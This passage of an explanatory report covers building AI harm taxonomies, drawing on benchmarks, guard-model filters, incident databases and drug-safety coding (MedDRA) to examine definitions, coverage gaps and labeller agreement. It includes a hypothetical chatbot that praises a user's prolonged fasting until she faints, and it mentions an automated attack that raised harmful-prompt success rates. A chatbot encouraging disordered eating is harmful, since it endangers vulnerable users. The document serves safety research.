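# Building and maintaining harm taxonomies for AI safety data

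## What harm taxonomies do in AI safety data

A harm taxonomy is a set of defined categories of harm or hazard, usually arranged in levels. Typical categories include violent crime, privacy, hate, and suicide and self-harm. AI companies, researchers and public bodies use taxonomies to label training and test data, decide what automatic filters block, and sort incident reports. Harms without a category tend not to be labelled, filtered or counted.

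No standard list exists. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI, holds 26 entries, one of which divides the field into three areas and another into 20. The taxonomies in use fall into four main families:

- Benchmarks are standard tests of how models behave. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a current one from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers.
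- Filters, also called guard models, classify what goes into or comes out of an AI system as allowed or harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA offers on its developer site, is an example.
- Incident databases collect reports of real events. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows several schemes that its editors apply to the same events.
- Risk repositories gather risks that researchers have described, whether or not they have occurred. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, presents one with 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

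### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

Safety engineers distinguish between these words, though other people often use them interchangeably. For example, a chatbot might write an extreme fasting plan for anyone who asks, including a user with an eating disorder.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source or situation that could lead to harm | The chatbot produces such plans on request |
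| Harm | Damage or loss that a person, group or institution suffers | The user follows the plan and falls ill |
| Risk | The likelihood of harm combined with its severity | How probable it is that users follow such plans, and how ill they would become |
| Incident | A recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did | A newspaper reports the illness and a database adds an entry |

This report uses "harm" and "hazard" as defined in an international engineering standard, which *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also adopted. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI hazard differently, as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore a hazard in OECD statistics but an incident under the definitions above, so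 anyone who adds up counts from two databases needs to check which definitions each one uses.

The distinction between hazard and harm also limits what a benchmark can measure. The MLCommons categories sort hazardous text, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the working group did not develop them to assess the risk of actual harm. A poor score means that a chatbot often produces hazardous text, but only evidence from the chatbot's use can show how many people that text has hurt.

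A single incident can involve several harms. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) discusses "swatting" attacks, in which anonymous callers use synthetic voices to report false emergencies and get armed police sent to a school or a home. The people inside may suffer injury, distress or damage to property, although they never used the speech generator. The police officers are deceived, and they are also the ones who use force. A database that records only one harm and one victim per incident would omit most of this.

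### One category from definition to count

Most of these lists include the category "suicide and self-harm," which is an example of how a definition of a few lines affects what a filter flags and what a statistic counts.

A harm taxonomy starts as part of a policy, the written rules on what each category includes and excludes. Under the AILuminate policy, a response is a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. A response may give information about these subjects, and may even encourage smoking or extreme sports, since self-harm is not the aim of either. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first filter of that name, sets a stricter rule for users who express an intent to harm themselves: any reply without links to health resources is a violation. An entirely supportive reply without those links would pass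 under the first policy and fail under the second, though the two categories have almost the same name.

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, responses or records that people have labelled by harm category. For AILuminate, contractors produced 1,000 English prompts per category for the official test and another 1,000 for a practice set. Some prompts imitate a user who asks directly, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. Meta's specialists labelled 13,997 prompts and as many responses for the first Llama Guard. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm. The team set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation. If the random split kept the categories in proportion, there were about 67 self-harm prompts to train the filter and about 22 to test it.

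The filter is a model trained on such examples, and the taxonomy supplies its classes. Llama Guard receives the categories and their descriptions, followed by the conversation to check. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated, such as S11 for self-harm in Llama Guard 4. That version takes most of its categories from MLCommons.

AILuminate then uses the same category to test chatbots. It gives a chatbot its 1,000 self-harm prompts, and a panel of evaluator models judges each answer. The score is the percentage of answers that violate the policy. To grade the chatbot, MLCommons divides this score by that of a reference system. If 12 of the 1,000 answers are violations and the reference system scores 2%, the chatbot scores 1.2% and the ratio is 0.6. Its grade is "Good", which covers ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. "Excellent" requires a score of 0.1% or lower, so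 a chatbot with two violations would miss it.

After release, the evidence consists of incidents. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker in which a language model sorts 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity. Analysts can then count incidents by category. MIT reports, for instance, that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. These counts are hard to connect to benchmark results because incident databases use their own categories. Under the OECD definition, a suicide that a chatbot encouraged counts as "injury or harm to the health of a person", which also covers a crash caused by a self-driving car. To compare test scores with incident counts, an analyst needs a crosswalk, a table that maps one taxonomy's categories to another's.

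### What happens without the category

Without a self-harm category, annotators would have no rule for marking an answer that encourages self-injury, because MLCommons instructs them to judge by the policy alone, whatever their personal views. The dataset would also lose its 2,000 self-harm prompts, since contractors spread their prompts evenly over the listed hazards.

Llama Guard was deliberately trained to pass harmful content when the relevant category is missing from its instructions. Inan and colleagues wanted customers to be able to switch categories off, so in some training examples they deleted the violated categories from the list the filter receives and changed the correct answer to "safe". This is useful for a service that permits adult content. The drawback is that a "safe" output doesn't show whether the content is harmless or the relevant category was never checked.

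Leaving a harm out of the taxonomy may even improve the overall test score. Suppose a chatbot is tested on 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories, and gives 200 bad answers in self-harm and 10 in each of the others. It fails on 310 of 12,000 prompts, or 2.6%. Without the self-harm prompts, the same chatbot fails on 110 of 11,000, or 1%. Incidents involving the missing harm end up under a broader heading or in a residual category such as "other", where a rise is hard to notice. Time quoted Simon Mylius, one of the researchers behind the MIT tracker, as saying that before his team added categories to the AI Incident Database, its lack of structure made it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

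This thought experiment somewhat overstates the loss, since categories overlap. If the first Llama Guard policy lost its drugs category, some drug offences would still fall under its catch-all for criminal activities that fit nowhere else. The policy has no similar fallback for self-harm. The chatbot's own training may also lead it to refuse dangerous requests that no filter checks. But such gaps do occur in practice. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with Perspective API, an older tool for moderating online comments, they found that Perspective API had no self-harm category.

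### Three kinds of coverage gap

A harmful answer can reach a user because of a fault in the taxonomy, the dataset or the filter. People probably confuse the three because the user sees the same result in each case, but each fault needs a different repair.

A taxonomy has a gap when none of its categories covers a harm. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, and found gaps in both. Some harms in the posts had no place in the MIT scheme, including the grief people feel when a company discontinues their AI companion or changes its personality. The Reddit taxonomy had no counterpart for 3 of the 24 MIT subdomains, including the concentration of power, which people rarely post about as an everyday experience.

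A category's name is weak evidence that a taxonomy covers a harm, so an auditor has to read the category's annotation rule too. AILuminate, for example, has a category for specialised advice, which includes health. Annotators are told to ignore accuracy and check only whether the answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer. An answer that gives a wrong drug dose therefore passes if it also warns the user to consult a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the things that the benchmark does not test.

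A dataset gap is a category in the taxonomy that has no examples in the data. The early MLCommons benchmark had 13 hazard categories but tests for only seven of them. Vidgen and colleagues disclosed this and warned against using that version to assess real systems. It contained 43,090 prompts, so a large total is little evidence that every category has examples.

A filter gap occurs when a filter misses a harm even though the category and the examples are both in place. The usual measure is recall, the share of harmful items that a filter flags. In Meta's tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% on English responses and an average of 43% across seven other languages. Recall was 41% for prompts with one image and 61% for prompts with several. These figures are averages over 13 equally weighted categories, so recall for self-harm alone could be much higher or lower.

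A team that mistakes one gap for another can waste effort or make the filter worse. More training does not help a filter whose policy omits the harm. If annotators label new examples under that policy, they mark the harmful ones as safe, and training on those labels reinforces the omission. Adding a category to the written taxonomy does not change the test score until someone writes test prompts for it. It makes sense to read the policy first, then count the labelled examples, then measure recall.

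### Why drug safety is a useful comparison

Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use. It works from adverse events, which are unwanted medical events that follow taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused them. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) adapt its methods to AI systems in healthcare and suggest that they could also be used in other fields. Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. Three features of drug safety make the comparison useful for taxonomies in general.

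Regulators approve medicines before anyone knows all their harms. Balendran and colleagues note that studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants and often leave out the very young, the very old and people with several illnesses. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Likewise, if a chatbot fails on one self-harm prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss the failure about nine times in ten. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many AI risks also depend on context and may become apparent only after release.

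Reports of the harms that do emerge come as free text. Patients, carers, doctors and manufacturers can all report a suspected reaction to a medicine, and they describe it in their own words. Evidence about AI comes in much the same form, as news stories, complaints and social media posts. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's open reporting systems let it watch for risks that nobody specified beforehand, which a test with a fixed list of prompts cannot do.

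Someone must then sort these descriptions into categories, which determine what anyone can count. Drug regulators use a shared vocabulary for this, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which arranges medical terms in levels. Healthcare AI has no equivalent. Balendran and colleagues warn that hospitals with different coding standards may report the same AI failure differently, which makes the incident harder to assess.

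The comparison has limits. A medicine usually keeps its formula for years, but a developer may change a model several times a year, so reports under one product name can concern different systems. Some AI users also deliberately look for ways to cause harm. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which an automated attack raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Many AI harms are also contested. When two members of Rowe and colleagues' team checked whether the harm labels on 60 Reddit posts were correct, they agreed on only 72% of them.

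## Turning a report into a category

Coding means assigning a reporter's own words to a standard term or category. Drug safety staff have done this for decades, with a vocabulary far larger than the AI taxonomies described above. A few studies have measured how often they make mistakes. AI teams can use the same method, but they should expect similar errors.

### From a patient's words to a count

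Suppose a patient says that a new tablet makes her feel "queasy". Several people handle that remark before it is counted in a statistic. In a clinical trial, the investigator decides whether to write it down, and a coder working for the trial's sponsor then chooses a term for it. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) points out that investigators may leave an event out if they believe the drug did not cause it. For reports about medicines already on sale, a regulator may do the coding. Australia's regulator assigns the terms before a report enters its database, according to the TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*.

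The coder keeps the patient's words, or "verbatim text", and looks for the closest match among MedDRA's lowest level terms, which include synonyms, spelling variants and everyday expressions. After that the coder has nothing more to choose. Each lowest level term belongs to exactly one preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept, and the three broader levels follow automatically. The table traces "queasy" upwards, using an example from Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*

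| Level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | 90,471 | Queasy |
| Preferred term | 27,163 | Nausea |
| High level term | 1,739 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | 337 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |

These counts are for version 28.1, of September 2025. Version 29.0 followed in March 2026, as the newsletter RegIntelHub reported.

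Analysts usually count preferred terms, which loses some detail. In MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), "Bruising of face" and "Bruising of leg" both belong to the preferred term "Contusion". "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea", an old compound term that coders may no longer use for new reports, belongs to "Vomiting", so a count of preferred terms omits the other two symptoms. MedDRA also leaves out laboratory values, the patient's age and sex, and most descriptions of severity. Anyone who needs these has to store them in other fields.

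Many reports do not match a term as neatly as "queasy" does. *CTG-DB* (2026) describes a database built from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. Its developers matched 18% of the distinct adverse event descriptions to MedDRA exactly and another 41% by fuzzy matching, which accepts similar text. About four in ten descriptions had no match. Each wording counts once in these figures, however rare it is, and common wordings may match more often.

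A match can also be wrong. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) used a language model to build a list of known side effects. Its high matching rate shows only that the chosen terms exist in MedDRA. Some of them were just the nearest available term, and the overall accuracy figures don't show which ones. A reader who has the original words can find out by comparing them with the chosen terms.

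Coders can give a report a broader term, or several terms, when no single precise term fits. In *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022), researchers coded nearly 1.2 million events from 28 statin trials. A program looked for an exact lowest level term, the most specific kind, then for a broader one, and people handled the remaining events. The researchers coded 99% of events at the lowest level and the rest at a broader level. In *Patient-tailored symptom tracking in endometriosis*, researchers coded 228 symptoms and conditions that patients had described in their own way, and kept several terms where more than one was clinically appropriate.

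### What MedDRA replaced

Before MedDRA, most European organisations coded adverse reactions with WHO-ART, a World Health Organization vocabulary, and American ones usually used COSTART, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Japan had its own version, and many companies modified whichever list they used. A company might also code its trials with a general classification of diseases and its later reports with one of these lists. Combining the data required converting one vocabulary into another, which could lose or distort information.

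MedDRA first came out in March 1999. Many regulators, including the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, now require it for adverse event reports, according to O’Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. All three work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA.

Early tests, two of which Schroll and colleagues summarise, suggested that coders could describe events more accurately with MedDRA. In 1996, Brown and colleagues found an exact or acceptable MedDRA term for 90% of the side effects in British product information. A year later, they found exact or acceptable matches for 90% of one trial's adverse events with MedDRA and 62% with COSTART. However, MedDRA's developers had imported all of COSTART, so MedDRA was very unlikely to do worse.

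The 1997 test also showed that recoding a finished trial in a new vocabulary can change its results. Coders used 267 different MedDRA codes for the same events that 169 COSTART codes had covered, and the list of the ten most common adverse events changed substantially. An AI team that moves its incident records to a finer taxonomy should expect similar changes and should not report them as trends.

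### How often coders disagree

Schroll and colleagues found only one study in the literature that measured whether two people code the same adverse event the same way. Toneatti and colleagues gave 260 descriptions from a clinical trial to two experienced coders, who worked independently and were using MedDRA for the first time. The coders chose different preferred terms for 32 events, or 12%. At higher levels of the MedDRA hierarchy, the difference fell to around 5%, so many of the conflicting terms were closely related.

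Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. A medical committee reviewed the codes and found errors in 8% of the cases that the coders had considered easy. When the team later coded 1,640 events, about 10% of the codes were inaccurate. This single study of two people who were new to the vocabulary gives only a rough idea of the error rate elsewhere. It does suggest that a second coder is worthwhile even for reports that look simple, and that someone with medical knowledge should check a sample of the codes both coders agree on.

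The statin researchers had at least two people code every event without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and the coders settled differences by discussion. Two clinicians handled the outcomes that mattered most to the project, such as muscle problems and diabetes, and clinicians sampled the other outcomes from time to time.

Language models make mistakes similar to those of the two coders. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) tested several models on notes from outpatient clinics, and near misses were usually in the same family of codes as the right answer. Larger models generally did better, but size alone did not solve the problem. Models trained on hospital inpatient records did poorly on the outpatient notes, which were shorter and more varied. The models tested are now well behind the best available, but unfamiliar records may still be a problem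 when classifying AI harms. A classifier developed on news stories could do worse on two-line complaints from users.

### Suicidal events under other names

A well-known coding failure in drug safety comes from Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The original publication described the drug as "generally well tolerated", but the paroxetine group had unusually many cases of "emotional lability", a term that normally means rapid changes of mood. The FDA and independent experts later examined the data and found that the investigators had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. The investigators had coded other suicidal patients under aggression or worsening depression, so a reader who searched the published table for suicide would have found none of the suicidal patients.

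Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was probably deliberate, but careful coders can also scatter suicidal events across several terms. Under the official 2011 coding manual that the review cites, coders record an intentional overdose as an overdose. They record a cut wrist as a self-inflicted laceration, unless the text clearly states that the patient meant to die. The rule stops coders from guessing at a patient's intentions, but it also makes suicide attempts harder to find.

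Antidepressant trials varied in how they coded suicidal events, so the FDA commissioned suicide experts at Columbia University to review the reports again. According to *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), the experts classified the events by a single scheme, without knowing who had received the drug or a placebo. Across 23 trials in young people, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 2.77. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The review included unpublished trials, so the new codes were not the only change. In October 2004 the FDA required antidepressants to carry a "black box" warning, its most prominent type.

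When the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, reviewed its paroxetine trials in children and adolescents, its reviewers also found suicide-related events in more patients on the drug (3.4%) than on placebo (0.9%). They too did not know which treatment each patient had received. Depression questionnaires from the same trials included questions about suicide, but the answers to those questions showed no difference between the groups.

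The scheme, now called the Columbia Classification Algorithm for Suicide Assessment, has nine codes. Four are for completed suicide, suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicidal thoughts. Two are for self-injury, one for when the patient had no suicidal intent and one for when the intent is unknown. Two more are for when the record has too little information, one for deaths and one for non-fatal events. The last is for accidents and other medical or psychiatric events. Reviewers can therefore record that they do not know whether an event was suicidal.

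In *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*, Bushe and Savill (2013) show how to apply such a scheme to old records. They worked for Eli Lilly and re-examined five of the company's trials comparing two drugs for attention deficit disorder. A computer searched the records for text fragments such as "overdose", "injure" and "suic". Two trained reviewers read each patient's summary without knowing the treatment, and a third reviewer helped when the two disagreed.

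The reviewers found five possible events. Two were suicidal thoughts. In the third, a patient had taken nine capsules in a day, according to a comment on the record, and the reviewers coded this as self-injury with unknown intent. They had too little information to classify the other two, a cigarette burn and an unspecified injury. The total is two or five, depending on which codes an analyst includes. Five events are far too few to tell which drug is safer, but the example shows why the text matters, because the reviewers would probably have missed the nine capsules without the comment. If nobody asked patients about suicidal thoughts during a trial, the record may contain nothing to recode.

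### The dispute over the antidepressant warning

Critics of the FDA's warning have made two arguments. Gibbons and colleagues reanalysed trials of another antidepressant, fluoxetine, and concluded that it did not increase suicidality in young people. They had argued in 2007 that the warning itself did harm, because doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants and more young people then died by suicide.

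Spielmans and colleagues reject both claims. The fluoxetine analysis relied on a question from a depression questionnaire, the sort of measure that had failed to detect the events in the paroxetine trials. American youth suicides did rise between 2003 and 2004, but the warning appeared only in October 2004 and cannot explain a whole year's increase. Spielmans and colleagues openly defend the warning, so their account of the critics is not neutral. Their objection to the questionnaire is still persuasive because it rests on a direct comparison within the same trials. Recoding the trials cannot settle how the warning affected suicides.

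Correctly categorized events can still produce a misleading comparison. A publicly funded trial that used the Columbia scheme compared fluoxetine, placebo and talking therapy in depressed adolescents. In the first 12 weeks, 10 of 109 patients on fluoxetine and 3 of 112 on placebo had a suicidal event. A later paper reported totals of 16 and 12 over 36 weeks, but nine of the 12 patients in the "placebo" group were taking an antidepressant when the event occurred. The paper counted patients under the treatment they were first assigned, which hid most of the difference between the groups even though the events had the right codes.

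### Coding a complaint about a chatbot

Here is an invented complaint of the kind an AI company might receive:

> "I told it I wanted to stop eating for a bit. It cheered me on every single day and said I was so disciplined. On day five I fainted at work. It was never like this before the update."

A useful record would keep four things apart.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter's text | The complaint, word for word |
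| Observed event | The user reports fainting on the fifth day of a fast, and says that the chatbot praised the fast daily |
| Suspected cause | The user blames the chatbot's praise and a recent update; nobody has confirmed either |
| Category | Suicide and self-harm, under the AILuminate policy |

The company should also store the model version, the date, and the taxonomy version. The taxonomy version matters because a term can move between categories when the taxonomy is updated. When Toneatti and colleagues moved their data from MedDRA version 5.0 to 6.1, 9% of the lowest level terms in the data changed their preferred term, their class or both.

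If the company keeps only the category, the complaint becomes one more case of "suicide and self-harm". A reader could easily assume that the user was suicidal, which the complaint does not suggest. The record omits the faint, so the case looks the same as one in which a tester saw a bad answer and came to no harm. It also omits the update, so an engineer checking whether complaints rose after it would have nothing to search for.

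Without the original text, the company also can't re-sort old complaints when it changes its categories. Suppose it has 400 complaints in this category and later decides to count eating disorders separately. If it kept the text, one person could sort them all in about 13 hours, at two minutes per complaint. If it didn't, all 400 stay in the old category and the new one starts at zero, which makes the problem look new.

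Reporting forms can cause the same loss before anyone starts coding. O'Hare and colleagues describe a World Health Organization form for reactions to vaccines, launched in 2021. Its users can write free text, pick a term from all of MedDRA or choose from a short list of common reactions. A complaint form for a chatbot could also offer a short list, but it should always include a box for the user's own words, because a new kind of problem will not be on the list.

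Complaints about chatbots need careful handling because they can include whole conversations, with medical details and other people's names. A company can limit access to the originals, remove names before labelling and publish only the coded fields. It could also hide the model's name from the person who chooses the category, much as the Columbia reviewers did not know the treatment. Hiding the name will work less well for AI, because users often name the product in the complaint or quote an answer in a recognisable style.

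AI reports are also harder to code than drug safety reports, which usually describe something that happened to a patient. Many AI reports contain only a troubling answer, with no sign that anyone acted on it. For these, the "observed event" field should record that the reporter described no injury or loss, so that analysts can later count them as hazards, separately from harms.

### When people disagree about an AI harm

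Two sensible people could put the fasting complaint into different categories. One might see disordered eating and choose self-harm, while the other might see no evidence of an eating disorder and choose specialised advice on health.

The 72% agreement on Rowe and colleagues' Reddit posts is hard to compare with the 88% in the MedDRA study. The MedDRA coders had to pick the same term out of thousands, whereas the two people who checked the Reddit posts only had to accept or reject an existing label, and two people who answer a yes-or-no question at random will agree quite often.

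Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If each person accepts half of the labels, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. If each accepts 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa falls to about 0.13. An agreement rate of 72% can therefore mean moderate agreement or almost none beyond chance. Anyone who publishes an agreement rate for AI harms should also say how many options the labellers had and how often they chose each one.

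A low score alone does not show what is wrong. Sometimes the report contains too little information, as with Bushe and Savill's unspecified injury. In those cases, neither more training for labellers nor a longer definition will help. The taxonomy needs a code for insufficient information, separate from "other", which is for harms that the labeller understands but cannot fit into any category.

A bad definition tends to produce disagreement concentrated between one pair of categories. If two people label 100 complaints and differ on 20, the team can list the pair of categories they chose for each of the 20. Perhaps 15 are split between self-harm and specialised advice. The team could then add a rule that praise for prolonged fasting counts as self-harm whether or not the user mentions an eating disorder, and ask new people to label a fresh set. If the split largely disappears, the definition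 was at fault. Another quick test is to compare the labels one level up in the taxonomy. If there is less disagreement at that level, as there was in the MedDRA study, it comes mostly from the boundary between neighbouring categories.

With a contested harm, by contrast, two labellers may accept the same facts and understand the same rule, yet disagree about whether a company should count it as a harm. They may disagree in this way about the grief that people in Rowe and colleagues' data felt when a company changed their AI companion. Each labeller will probably give the same answer if asked again a month later. For these harms, it is better to keep every labeller's answer, with a short reason, than to store only the majority view, which doesn't distinguish a vote of six to four from a vote of ten to nil.

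A strict policy can hide such a dispute. Annotators who follow AILuminate's exemption for answers that encourage smoking will agree with one another even if they all think those answers are harmful. Their high agreement score shows that the rule is clear, but it isn't evidence that exempting those answers is right.

The same caution applies when a language model does the labelling, as in MIT's incident tracker. A model may be very consistent and still repeat one mistake across thousands of records. To check for this, two people can label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and then all three sets of labels can be compared. The agreement between the two people is a sensible standard for the model. If they agree on only 72% of the sample, a model that matches one of them on 95% may have learned that person's habits rather than the definition.

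## How categories are arranged

Labellers sometimes disagree because of how their list is structured. The two people who read the fasting complaint could both be right, since "suicide and self-harm" describes what happened to the user and "specialised advice" describes the kind of answer the chatbot gave. An event can fit both categories, so the list needs a rule for such cases.

### What a category can divide by

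A category can describe the topic of some content, the cause of a harm, the kind of damage, the victim or the severity. Each of these is an axis of classification. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a case that can be classified on every axis. The Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child care benefits.

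| Axis | Question | Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What is the content or activity about? | Welfare fraud |
| Cause | Who or what brought the harm about, and was it deliberate? | A model that treated a second nationality as a high risk factor, and an authority that relied on it |
| Kind of damage | What did the victim lose? | Money and equal treatment |
| Victim | Who suffered? | Families, disproportionately immigrants |
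| Severity | How bad was it, and how widespread? | Debt for thousands of households |

Many taxonomies mix these axes in one list. Ghosh and colleagues name twelve hazard categories in the MLCommons benchmark. Four are kinds of crime: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, nonviolent crimes and child sexual exploitation. The other eight are hate, defamation, privacy, sexual content, intellectual property, specialised advice, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. "Sexual content" is a topic, while "defamation" is damage to a reputation. "Child sexual exploitation" differs from "sex-related crimes" by the age of the victim. A request for sexual material about a real child could fall under at least three categories. The AI Alliance, which lists the same twelve categories for version 1.1 on its site, explains that they focus on activities usually illegal in most jurisdictions, so legality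 is another axis.

Mixing axes also makes gaps hard to see. An editor can check a list of victims for missing groups, such as children, older people, companies and public bodies. The MLCommons list has a category for child victims but none for older people, and few readers would notice because the list isn't organized by victim.

This causes fewer problems for a benchmark than for an incident database. Contractors write each MLCommons prompt for one category, so nobody has to classify it afterwards, whereas incident reports arrive without a category.

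Mixing causes and effects in a hierarchy causes the worst problems. *Terminology integration and inconsistency identification of adverse event terminology* examines Japanese terms for problems with medical devices. The device lists put a cause under its effect, with "battery defect" under "charging defect", while the patient lists put an effect under its cause, with "bone fracture" under "trauma". When the researchers merged the industry's lists, they found pairs of terms in which each term was both above and below the other. An analyst can't total everything under a term if the hierarchy loops back to that term.

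Instead of a single list of categories, a taxonomy can have a separate field for each axis. Suppose a team wants to distinguish 12 topics, 3 causes, 6 kinds of damage, 5 types of victim and 4 levels of severity. A single list would need 4,320 categories to cover every combination, while five separate fields need only 30 values in total.

MIT researchers gave the AI Risk Repository two taxonomies after trying to merge existing ones. Slattery explains that some of the frameworks they collected had categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", and others had ones such as "Noisy Training Data". These two kinds of category don't correspond neatly, so the repository has a causal taxonomy, which covers who or what causes a risk, whether it is intentional and when it occurs, and a domain taxonomy, which covers the subject. Users can combine the two, for instance to find only the unintentional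 forms of discrimination.

Separate fields require more decisions for each record, and often the source doesn't contain the answer. In the 2025 version of the repository, which had 1,612 risks, coders recorded only what each document stated. They chose "other" for who or what causes the risk in 20% of cases, for intent in 31% and for timing in 25%. These figures are useful because they show how often risk frameworks leave the cause unclear, which a single list would hide.

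### Several parents and one primary class

MedDRA mixes axes too, but its developers planned for the overlaps. Of its 27 system organ classes, some group events by cause, such as infections, and others by the affected part of the body, such as gastrointestinal disorders. Three more cover surgical and medical procedures, social circumstances, and problems with products. The class for neoplasms includes growths anywhere in the body, as the TGA points out, so it is bound to overlap with the classes for individual organs.

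A preferred term can belong to as many of these classes as apply, and MedDRA's maintainers name one as its primary class. In an example from MedDRA MSSO, a polyp in the ear has ear disorders as its primary class and neoplasms as its secondary class. An analyst who searches either class will find it, but a table that covers all the classes lists it only under ear disorders.

Suppose a database has 100 reports, each with one preferred term, and 30 of those reports have a term that belongs to two classes. Adding up the class totals would give 130 reports if each report were counted in every class its term belongs to, and 100 if it were counted only in the term's primary class.

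The primary class is normally the part of the body where the problem appears. Congenital conditions, neoplasms and infections are exceptions, although cysts and polyps follow the normal rule. If a term fits more than one exception, congenital conditions take priority, then neoplasms, then infections. For example, a congenital teratoma, a tumour present from birth, counts as a congenital condition. The developers made these exceptions so that routine tables would show all events of each kind together, making a rise easier to notice.

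Some classes share no terms with other classes, so an analyst can miss relevant terms. "Diabetes mellitus" belongs to both the metabolic and endocrine classes, but "Blood glucose increased" belongs only to "Investigations", the class for test results. Someone looking for signs of diabetes has to search all three.

An AI team could adopt the same system and decide in advance which category takes priority. It might put child sexual abuse material first, then physical injury, then everything else. The order is partly a judgement about which harms the team most wants to notice, so the team should publish it.

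The method is harder to apply to AI incidents, because incidents with the same name vary more than medical symptoms do. MedDRA's maintainers can settle the classes of "nausea" once, since nausea is always a gastrointestinal symptom. But a fake nude image may show an adult or a child, and the person who made it may or may not have threatened the victim. The team would need either narrower terms or a way to attach extra categories to an individual record.

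### Rules for a vocabulary that will change

Cimino (1998), in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, drew twelve requirements from about a decade of research on medical vocabularies. They still serve as a checklist. SNOMED International's teaching guide *Medical Vocabularies*, based on the January 2026 rules for a large vocabulary used in clinical records, explains how that vocabulary meets each one. Four matter most when a list is going to change.

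**Permanent concepts.** A concept's meaning should never change, though editors may rename the concept or mark it as inactive. In Cimino's example, editors could rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when another kind came into use, because the old term had always meant the implantable kind. They could not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because some patients with the old diagnosis may have had something else. An AI team with a category called "deepfakes" should not rename it "non-consensual sexual imagery", because some of the old records will be about fake political speeches or scam calls.

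**Identifiers without meaning.** Cimino objects to codes that show a category's place in the hierarchy, such as 1280 under 1200 under 1000. Such a scheme can run out of numbers, a concept can't be moved without invalidating its code, and a concept with two parents would need two codes. MedDRA uses eight-digit codes that contain no information about the term. Its developers numbered the original terms alphabetically from 10000001, and each new term gets the next number.

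Newer AI taxonomies often don't follow this advice. MIT's subdomain 4.3 has to stay in domain 4 to keep its number. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes HARM66+, in which every code includes the harm's position. Fraud appears in it twice, as A.E4.01 under economic and corporate harm and as H.H6.03 under harm to a person's finances or job. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to empty both a company's account and a customer's, a labeller has to choose one code or use both, and the codes don't show that both mean fraud. Giving fraud a single code with two parent categories would avoid this.

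Cimino's example of a concept with several parents is hepatorenal syndrome, kidney failure in people with severe liver disease, which belongs under both kidney and liver diseases. Cimino accepts that computers handle a strict hierarchy more easily and suggests naming one parent as the main one where a program needs it. In MedDRA, the primary class is that main parent. A concept should also have the same subcategories wherever it appears, or two people who reach it by different routes will get different counts.

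**No "not elsewhere classified" terms.** This rule is harder to follow, and many working taxonomies break it.

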